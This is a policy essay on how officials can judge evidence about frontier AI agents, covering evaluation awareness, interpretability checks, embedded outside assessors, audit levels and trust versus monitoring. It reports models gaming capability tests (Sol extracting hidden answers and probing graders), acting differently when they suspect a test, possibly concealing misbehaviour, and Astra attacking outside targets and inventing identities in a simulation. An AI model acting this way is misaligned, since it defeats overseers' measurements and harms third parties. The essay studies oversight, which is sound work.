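| Six models | OpenAI's test of whether models respect warnings | Chain of thought | 57.0% to 83.7% | Infobae |
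| The same six models | Comparable real coding work | Chain of thought | 4.6% to 23.5% | Infobae |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's automated audit | Internal states | 43% | cheema |

The tests and definitions differ, so the rates can't be compared across methods, but each method also shows a rise between models. GPT-5.5 showed awareness in 27.7% of Apollo's samples at the setting where Astra reached 41.1%. Sol's rate on the replayed tasks was 2.8%, and three earlier Claude models scored between 32% and 36% on Anthropic's measure. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models also rose, from almost no awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

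Counts based on the chain of thought miss any awareness of being tested that the model does not write down. They may miss more in future, since UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor models are weakening. The counts also include mistakes, such as models that thought they were being tested while doing real coding work. Such mistakes can be dangerous, because a model that takes a live database for a mock-up may be careless with it.

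The newest study, by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, compared how well six models respected warnings in OpenAI's test and in similar real work. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, whereas the usual worry is that a model will behave better when it detects a test. Performance apparently depended on how a model interpreted the test's purpose. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly identified it as respecting warnings, and 22.8% of the time when they took it to be resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests to real cases only approximately and that six models is a small sample.

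Other results are mixed. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* found in 2025 that GPT-5 showed awareness of being in an alignment test in 14% of samples. Within any one type of test, those samples were not consistently more or less deceptive than the others. On Astra's replayed tasks, OpenAI excluded every case in which either Astra or Sol mentioned a test, and Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is some evidence that Astra actually behaves better, although unspoken awareness could have affected both models.

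An official cannot correct for evaluation awareness by taking a fixed amount off every good result, because awareness may have pushed the result either way. cheema complains that Anthropic reports how often awareness shaped a choice but says little about whether the choices became better or worse. Apollo tested Astra for only three days and found high rates of awareness, so it said that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

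### Evidence from inside the model

If a model can control the behaviour testers see, they can try to examine its internal workings, which it cannot control so easily. Researchers can suppress a pattern inside the model that accompanies awareness of being tested and see whether behaviour changes. Anthropic tried this on Claude Opus 4.6, in an experiment quoted on Igor Ivanov's shortform page. Suppressing one such pattern made the model mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more. Random changes, made to check whether any damage to the model would do the same, had much smaller effects. Some of the model's good behaviour in tests therefore probably depended on recognising them. A speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* says similar results are consistent with a causal effect, but acknowledges that questions about causality remain open.

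Seth and Sankarapu want outside evaluators to collect evidence of this kind routinely, alongside ordinary tests. Their proposed pilot uses three methods:

- a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained to recognise something, such as deception, in the model's internal activity;
- activation patching, in which researchers replace part of that activity to find out which parts cause a behaviour;
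- a comparison of the model before and after safety training, to check that the training produced the internal pattern.

An independent body would set minimum scores in advance. The evaluator would repeat the developer's analysis with a fixed computing budget, inside a secure environment that kept the weights sealed, and would publish the result even if the analysis failed.

Early results are somewhat encouraging. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They also describe a contest to uncover a model's hidden objective, in which teams with tools for reading its internals did better than a team without access to data. That team's lack of data makes it hard to tell how much the tools helped.

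The pilot would do less to support claims that a model lacks something, such as hidden aims, than its place in the argument suggests. It covers only claims that an evaluator can check against cases with known answers, such as the claim that a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. Nobody has such cases for the hidden aims of a new model. A probe that recognises the kinds of deception researchers have staged might miss a kind they have not thought of. The secure environments can also handle only models of up to about 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), which excludes the largest models for now.

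Seth and Sankarapu accept several of these limits, including that a probe can give repeatable results without having found the real cause of a behaviour, and that a developer could train a model to pass. To address the first problem, they would require all three methods to agree. If that fails, they say, governments should narrow the claims that they ask developers to support. Governments would be right to do this now, without waiting for the pilot. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) likewise think that methods that look inside models are promising but not mature enough to make up for weaker evidence elsewhere. Their report for the UK AI Security Institute, *Loss of Oversight*, drew on interviews with 25 experts.

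### GPT-5.6 Sol and its three time horizons

Even a claim about capability can be difficult to test when a model cheats. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. A longer horizon suggests that the model can do more work without help, including AI research. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it put hidden code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests used to mark its work.

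METR then had to decide how to score the attempts in which Sol cheated, and the answer depended almost entirely on that decision.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

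Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* equates 270 hours with nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underrate Sol, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting it as a success credits Sol with answers it got by cheating. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR had few long tasks to begin with; The Decoder notes that only five of its 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more.

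If a law applied to models with a time horizon above 40 hours, Sol would be exempt under METR's usual method and covered under the other two. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. An official could easily have applied the same threshold to an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, because METR estimated its horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

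METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores OpenAI had shared, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. The conclusion is reasonable, but an official who relies on it also relies partly on the developer's figures.

METR took some reassurance from the cheating, because OpenAI had caught and reported misbehaviour that Sol made little effort to hide, and might catch something worse too. METR added that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Less than three months later, OpenAI released Astra, which misbehaved much less in most of the company's tests and mentioned being in a test more often. OpenAI's results somewhat favour better training as the explanation for the improvement, but they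 cannot rule out better concealment.

### Decisions that tests can support

Most decisions can be made without proving that a model has no hidden aim. The benefits official may only have to choose between two models, and a test can rank them correctly even if it overstates or understates both failure rates. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with email, browsing and project-management tools, and gave them deliberately confusing instructions. When the models were also told when to ask for a user's approval, Astra produced an unwanted outcome in 3.0% of cases and Sol in 8.0%. Without those approval rules, Sol's rate was 18.8%. An official who could afford only Sol should therefore insist on the rules. An official using an agent built on Astra should not expect them to do much to protect claimants' data, because Astra's data-leak rate was 4.3% without the rules and 4.5% with them.

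Before Astra's release, the UK AI Security Institute tested it in simulations of difficult hacking exercises. Internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and other AI models played the part of the outside world. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond the exercise and attacked outside targets. Its methods included writing malicious code for an open-source project and inventing identities to deceive the project's developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. An organisation using the model can act on that difference by stating exactly what is off limits. However, it should not treat the instruction as a guarantee, because two failures in 500 are compatible with a true rate of about 1.3%, even in conditions identical to the simulation.

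The institute also found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research unprompted. OpenAI's summary doesn't give the number of runs for this result, so readers cannot calculate an upper limit on how often such sabotage might occur. The institute warned that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, that this may have affected its actions, and that the tests covered only a narrow range of bad behaviour. The attacks are relevant despite Astra's suspicion, because in earlier security incidents models from other companies had declared parts of a real environment simulated before acting outside their permitted limits.

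Tests can also help improve systems after something has gone wrong. OpenAI turned incidents with its long-running models into new evaluations, and says that models that scored better on them then behaved more safely in real use. This is the company's own account, but it is right to check whether better scores go with fewer failures outside the test.

Jordan Taylor, writing for himself rather than the institute, calls present oversight "pretty decent" because people can usually catch models that deliberately do bad things. But *Loss of Oversight* warns that models that recognise and adapt to tests already threaten the validity of some alignment audits, and Infobae reports that OpenAI has observed that a test environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco propose that every major evaluation should expire unless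 someone shows that it still measures what it should. Under that proposal, the ministry's contract would name the version of the agent that passed, the cases it was tested on, and the date by which the vendor must retest it on new cases.

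## Outside assessors and what they may see and publish

The ministry could rely on a report from an outside assessor that has examined the agent, or its underlying model, rather than retesting the agent itself. The official would then depend on the assessor's word instead of the vendor's, which helps her if the assessor has no stake in the sale and understands the system better than she does. She can also check whether the assessor's earlier reports proved accurate.

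An official can rely on an outside assessor's judgment in place of her own only if the assessor has seen enough to support its conclusions, is competent to interpret what it saw, can reach an unwelcome conclusion without being penalized, and is free to publish. Strength in one respect does not make up for weakness in another. An honest expert who saw only a sales demonstration knows little more than the official does, and even one who saw everything can't help her if the findings can't be published.

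### What an assessor can see

Seth and Sankarapu's scale puts access in a single order, from questions alone to the privileges of a state body, but developers can grant several kinds separately:

- queries to the finished model;
- less restricted queries, which may include the raw chain of thought, versions without safeguards, and checkpoints (copies of the model that the developer saves during training);
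- the weights;
- records, such as source code, training data, the rewards the model received in training, monitoring logs and incident reports;
- staff, who can explain the records and mention problems that nobody wrote down.

The access an assessor needs depends on the claim it is checking. Queries are enough to show that the benefits agent can read handwriting. To find out whether training rewarded a model for deceiving people, an assessor would want the training records, and to find out whether managers ignore warnings, it would have to talk to staff.

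An assessor can have extensive access of one kind and little of another. For a 2025 review of Anthropic's own report on sabotage risk, METR received internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In a later review of how Anthropic assessed the risks of automating AI research, METR read five passages that were missing from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Such access lets a reviewer judge whether a company's argument is coherent, but the reviewer still depends on the company to hand over the relevant documents.

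The timing of access matters too. Until recently, outside assessors often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that some of the worst risks may come from models a company uses only internally, and that many risks depend as much on the company's monitors and procedures as on the model. It concludes that outside testing needs embedded evaluators, meaning assessors who work inside the developer with nearly the same access as an employee. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but its point about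 timing is hard to dispute.

METR had already tried assessing companies instead of releases. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company provided its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and confidential information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which confidential details METR could include in the public report.

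### The four AI Assurance Levels

An outside assessor's report may be based on a week of queries or on months spent examining a company's records, and officials need to know which. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this. It defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information.

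| Level | How far the auditor relies on the company | What a clean audit can rule out | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavily | Faults in a particular system, provided the company's information is accurate | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Less, because the auditor sees more non-public information | Some failings in how the whole company manages risk, as well as faults in its systems | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
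| AAL-3 | Less again, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | More failings across the company, though not every serious deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Hardly at all | Any deception by the company large enough to matter to the result | Not yet feasible |

An official who relies on an audit at either of the two feasible levels is therefore still relying partly on the developer's honesty. Such an audit may be enough if she worries that the developer has made a mistake, but no audit available in 2026 could fully reassure her that it isn't lying. Even AAL-4 covers only deception by the company. Because behavioural tests are limited, an auditor could establish that a developer had hidden nothing and still not know whether its model had a hidden aim.

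Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the whole company. A model can pass every test and still be dangerous if thieves can steal its weights or if managers overrule the safety team. Because systems change within days or weeks, auditors should list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding should lapse automatically when one of them fails. The full report could go to the company's board and sometimes to a regulator, while the public reads a redacted version.

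The proposal has unusually broad support. Its 48 authors include Stephen Casper and Rishi Bommasani, who had been on opposite sides of the argument over evidence-based policy, though listed authors do not necessarily agree with every claim. They also include staff of METR, Apollo Research and the non-profit AI research lab Transluce, organisations that would all have more work if audits became routine. This is a reason for some caution about how urgently they call for audits, but their criticism of present practice, including their own, is not self-serving.

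### The agreements of 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to let embedded evaluators into Anthropic, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised "employee-like access" in response. Anthropic described its arrangements on 15 October. According to Reuters, the company is developing three tiers of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier, and METR is in the third. Anthropic has also been working on an arrangement with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture.

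OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and describes agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally.

| Assessor | Chosen by | What it may see | What is off limits | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio (first tier) | Anthropic | Material for reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Matters outside that narrow scope | Only what Anthropic approves |
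| Second-tier assessors | Anthropic | More than the first tier | Employee-like access | Findings without approval; they can publicly challenge redactions |
| METR (third tier), six staff | Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams see | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Findings without a veto; it can publicly question Anthropic's narrow redactions |
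| Apollo Research, six staff for four months | OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Staff OpenAI has not approved, and material it withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | Two reports, from which OpenAI may remove confidential information |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Model internals, for monitoring and debugging training runs | Matters outside the agreed work | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
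| METR, for an alignment assessment | OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Other training runs, in the first phase | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce, six weeks on site | OpenAI | OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has not approved | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |

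(Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors.)

METR's terms with Anthropic come closest to those of an employee. METR's team has company laptops and office space, and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. But METR's access excludes model architecture. If a design change makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor, for example, METR might see the effect without being able to examine the cause.

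At OpenAI, critics objected most to the limits on assessors' conversations with employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, says that if an employee not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee is unlikely to report a safety problem on those terms. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

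Apollo also may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstanding. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. That gives readers some protection, because they would know which question OpenAI had declined to answer.

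In October, METR proposed that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that the agreed scope of METR's assessment was "less expansive" than this proposal. METR can still set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the chosen training run.

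Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because OpenAI chose to run it and the four assessors are credible. He concludes, however, that it does not meet Altman's promise, and he thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's findings may make OpenAI's models safer, but an official should not treat them as an outside check if they go mainly to the developer. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, was harsher, calling "employee-like access" an overpromise that the company wanted to drop quietly.

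### The quarrel over Apollo's scope

Apollo agreed to examine four claims about subversion, which means a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or controls. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that no model attempted it during internal use, and that reasoning behind it would be detectable. In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the scope of the whole assessment as "part of the training of one model".

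OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. He said that assessors had access to its largest training run so far, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes that neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether OpenAI had broken the agreement or the two sides had understood it differently.

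Records from one reinforcement learning run could help show whether that run encouraged subversion, but they would reveal little about other models. A claim that no model has attempted subversion during internal use would require records of internal use. Researchers at Nightingale predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

That outcome would still be of some use to officials, because Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says OpenAI agreed to let Apollo explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency". It lets readers tell whether an assessor looked for a problem and found none, or could not look. Without it, readers could easily mistake a short report that mentioned no subversion for good news.

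### Competence and capacity

Very few people know how to assess a frontier developer, and those who do have limited time to read its documents. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, who argues that six people cannot audit a frontier lab. Anthropic had compared METR's role to that of the examiners regulators place permanently in large banks. Krell replies that banks get whole teams of examiners who follow processes established over decades, whereas METR's six people would spend much of their time keeping up with internal documents while also designing their own evaluations.

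His objection weakens broad conclusions more than narrow ones. Six people may well be able to determine whether one monitor covers all of a company's coding agents, but they could not review every training run. Their report should identify the parts of the company they did not examine.

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows how quickly evidence can become too much for a small team to review. OpenAI first invited the researchers, two from METR and one from the non-profit Redwood Research, for two days. They eventually had six days over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. Because there was so much material, they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had much worse judgement than human researchers. One of the team, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was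 often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

Their candour helps an official decide how much weight to give the report. It also shows a problem that more access alone would not solve, because with a larger archive they would have had to delegate even more of the reading. To widen the pool of expertise, Brundage and colleagues suggest a programme to accredit auditors, with endorsements for particular specialities, and consortia in which several organisations combine their skills.

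### The dispute over what assessors may publish

Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". A few weeks later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's position seemed to have softened, at least with some evaluators.

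The companies feared that reports would reveal trade secrets or that embedded staff would take what they learned to a rival. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. The fear is reasonable, since METR has agreements with both companies. But the information a rival most wants is sometimes what a reader needs to judge a risk. For example, how a company rewards its models during training may be valuable to competitors and also be the best evidence of whether training encourages deception.

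Both companies disputed parts of the account. Anthropic said that the evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, and that it kept a right of approval only over new firms while they learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it sought only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters had also seen an existing contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Under such a contract, whoever decides what is confidential can limit what the evaluator publishes.

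Evaluators had set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton. It called for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On 14 October, METR also proposed private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's announcement a day later met the condition on openness fairly well for METR. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* quotes METR's commitment to "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations" of its work. SecureBio has much weaker rights and still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

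Even if a developer can veto publication, a published report from an honest assessor who found no serious fault is evidence about the model they examined. But officials would not see the blocked reports, and they could not tell a blocked report from an assessment that never took place, so they would probably overestimate how often models pass. Redactions do less damage if the assessor can point them out, because readers then know that something is missing and can ask a regulator to look at it.

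METR and Redwood had accepted weaker terms that summer. Between 21 July and 11 August, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to look for weaknesses in its internal monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* adds that OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary and that the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. Secrecy had some justification, since a full account of the flaws might have helped someone exploit them. OpenAI said it had since fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

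Assessors can also face subtler pressure than redaction. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face incident in response to OpenAI's comments, and OpenAI redacted non-public information. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received. They also admitted that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their judgement when they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

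Comments from the subject of a report are normal, and Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a chance to correct factual errors. Changes of emphasis are more worrying, because an official with ten minutes to read a report relies on its emphasis to see which of twenty findings are serious. She cannot correct for this if she does not know the wording was softened. Assessors could reduce the problem by giving a regulator the draft from before the developer commented.

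### Who chooses the assessor, and who pays

METR does not accept payment for its assessments, but its *Featured Research* acknowledges that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free tokens for using their models. Refusing fees removes one reason to please a developer, but METR still depends on developers for access. Its concern about deterring them shows that this dependence can affect a report. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

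Financial auditors have faced a similar conflict of interest for much longer. In 2000, the year before the energy company Enron collapsed, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned more from it in consulting and other fees than for the audit. Listed American companies still pay their own auditors, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the listed companies they audit, gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms.

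Environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provide more direct evidence that the arrangement matters. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were higher. In a two-year experiment, Esther Duflo and three other economists assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of payment. A pollution reading is also much easier to repeat than a judgement about a model's alignment.

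Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI auditors disclose their financial relationships, work on standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and observe cooling-off periods when they move between auditing and industry. They also recommend a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. OpenAI's protocols for its pilot also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, but OpenAI wrote the protocols and chose the four assessors.

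### Licensed private verifiers

Several American proposals would give private assessors a formal role in regulation. The government would decide which safety outcomes it wanted and license independent verification organisations (IVOs), which would compete to certify developers that met those outcomes. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, developed one version, called "regulatory markets". Dean Ball, a policy analyst, proposed another, which a non-profit called Fathom turned into model legislation. Supporters argue that officials understand AI less well than developers do and that fixed rules soon fall behind the technology. They say private verifiers could set better standards and keep them current.

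AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes several forms the idea has taken:

- The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would make the largest developers retain licensed verifiers that audit their risk management and report to federal overseers.
- Connecticut has created a pilot in which a state department may approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help a company in court without protecting it completely.
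- California's SB 813 would shield developers from tort liability (claims by people they have harmed) if they meet the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state's attorney general.

(Reports conflict on what happened to SB 813. AI Frontiers describes it as having failed in the 2026 session, while a later report has it signed into law.)

AI Frontiers objects that under these proposals developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers. A strict verifier would risk losing customers to a lenient one, so competition might lower standards. Supporters can reply that a lenient verifier could also lose its licence. That threat works only if the government can recognise a bad certificate, which requires some of the expertise that it lacks and that private verifiers were meant to provide. The government could partly solve this problem by repeating a random sample of assessments,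 as the economists did in Gujarat.

A shield from liability worsens the conflict of interest by giving the developer a stronger reason to find a lenient verifier. If the certificate is wrong, the people harmed may be unable to claim compensation. Connecticut's version is safer because a court can still question whether the certificate was justified.

### Insurers, industry bodies and public inspectors

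AI Frontiers would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, since an insurer, unlike a verifier, loses money if it is too lenient. Insurers could use similar past claims to price ordinary failures, such as an agent leaking medical files, but rare disasters remain hard to price. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide whether insurers may exclude AI risks from ordinary policies, and to require the frontier companies that governments buy from to carry explicit cover for those risks.

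A self-regulatory body would let the industry write and enforce rules for its own members. FINRA does this for American stockbrokers, charging its members fees and answering to the Securities and Exchange Commission. A similar body for AI could assign assessors to developers and pay the assessors from a common fund, so that no assessor depended on a single customer. But a handful of companies would provide most of the money and expertise, and they might agree on standards they could all easily meet. Government approval of the body's rules and seats for people outside the industry would make that harder.

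Public inspectors have no fees to lose, but they may still lack access. When the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026, its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test the final configuration before release. Although the institute was competent and independent, the public had to rely on OpenAI's word that the released safeguards worked. A legal right to test the final version, with enough time to do so, would have fixed this without any new testing method.

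### What governments have required so far

In late September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Independent evaluation is one of four safety measures in the one-page document, which Trump called "morally binding". The accord does not specify how evaluators should work, what they may see or who should choose them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented its November programme as supporting its commitments under the accord. Because the accord gives so little detail, a company could say the same of an assessment much narrower than OpenAI's. The accord may still make it harder for the six companies to refuse outside assessment altogether.

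State legislators have tried to give outside assessment a firmer legal basis, with SB 315 in Illinois and AB 1405 and SB 813 in California. The 2025 text of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct. Such a register would help an official find out who has audited a vendor and whether anyone has complained, though enrolment would not prove that an auditor does good work.

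Governments can also set terms as customers. Brundage and colleagues recommend that public bodies write audit requirements into their contracts, with stricter ones for uses such as health and defence. The benefits ministry could choose the assessor, pay it directly, and make access to the agent's logs, test cases and engineers a condition of the sale. It could also insist on receiving the report at the same time as the vendor. It would have less bargaining power with the frontier developer that licenses the underlying model, since one ministry's contract is worth little to such a large company. Several ministries buying together, or the national procurement office, would have a better chance of getting an assessor access to the model's records.

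## Monitoring as a substitute for trust

An assessor's report describes the agent as it was while the assessor had access to it. Once that access ends, the ministry can keep watching the agent and its vendor, or it can trust them. Some philosophers think these are alternatives because part of trusting someone is watching them less.

### Trust as watching less

In *Trusting Digital Technologies Correctly*, the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo equates trust with "delegation without supervision". In her example, Alice tells Bob that the grocery shop down the road is closed. Because Bob trusts her, he doesn't walk there to check or ask how she knows. Without such trust, people would spend much of their time checking on doctors, teachers and drivers instead of doing their own work. A New Statesman essay (2021) similarly argues that people would barely be able to act if they questioned every book,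 car and app each time they used it.

Taddeo also warns against what she calls "trust and forget", in which people stop noticing a technology until it goes badly wrong. Her example is COMPAS, software used in American criminal cases to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had wrongly rated 45% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants.

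*When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) uses a repeated game to study how much checking a trusting person can safely give up. In each round, two players either cooperate or defect. They earn 1 point each if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. Some players use tit-for-tat, copying the other player's last move, and lose 0.25 points a round for checking what that move was. Trusting players begin the same way, but after three rounds of cooperation they check only a quarter of the time, and they return to tit-for-tat if they discover a defection. Other players always cooperate, always defect, or cooperate until the other player trusts them and then defect.

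In a population of 100 players who tended to copy whoever scored well, the trusting strategy was the most common as long as checking deducted no more than about 0.3 points from a player's score. Tit-for-tat also did well when checking deducted nothing, but it quickly became less common as the deduction grew. When the deduction was large, most players defected. Trusting strategies also increased cooperation under most of the conditions Han and colleagues tried.

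Trusting players did badly when they checked too rarely, because their partners could then earn more by betraying them than by cooperating. Leaving aside the cost of checking, a player who cooperates with a truster for 50 rounds earns 50 points. A player who cooperates for three rounds and then defects can expect about 11 points if the truster checks a quarter of the time, because the truster discovers the betrayal after four rounds on average. If the truster checks only one round in 50, the betrayer can expect about 64 points.

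The length of the relationship and the stakes also matter. In relationships of about 20 rounds with very high stakes, the trusting strategy almost disappeared and betrayers took over. Betrayers gained a large advantage before trusters caught them, and trusters had too few rounds to make up the difference by cooperating with one another. Longer relationships made trust viable again. The result suggests that the ministry could reasonably relax its checks on a vendor's routine work after a good first year, but that a regulator should be slower to do so where one breach could earn the developer a fortune.

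Two of the model's assumptions limit how far officials can apply it. The model assumes that a check always reveals what the other player did, which is far from true of AI systems. It also assumes that the betrayer knows exactly when the truster will start checking less often. Han and colleagues call this the worst case for the truster and advise trusting players not to reveal their threshold. The ministry would likewise be unwise to tell its vendor when monthly checks will become yearly.

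### An honest treasurer and an unchecked supplier

People can monitor someone they trust, so trust is not simply the absence of monitoring. For example, a charity's director may have worked with her treasurer for 20 years and be willing to lend him her house keys, but still have an auditor go through his accounts every spring. She may want the audit because honest people make mistakes, or because the donors have never met him.

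Suppose a printing firm has twice overcharged the benefits ministry, but nobody at the ministry has time to check the firm's invoices and no other firm can do the work. The ministry doesn't trust the firm at all, yet monitors it as little as it would a supplier it trusted.

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2023), in *How much do you trust me?*, deal with the printing firm by making trust a matter of degree and taking account of what the truster expects. They calculate the "stakes" of relying on someone as

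*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*

where *p* is the truster's estimate of the chance of success, *G* the gain from success and *L* the loss from failure. In their example a chief executive, Claire, expects to gain $150,000 if her staff complete a project and lose $100,000 if they fail. She plans to spend $65,000 on monitoring them, which she thinks will give an 86% chance of success, so the stakes are $115,000. Other things being equal, Claire trusts her staff less the more she plans to monitor them, and more the higher the stakes are at a given level of monitoring.

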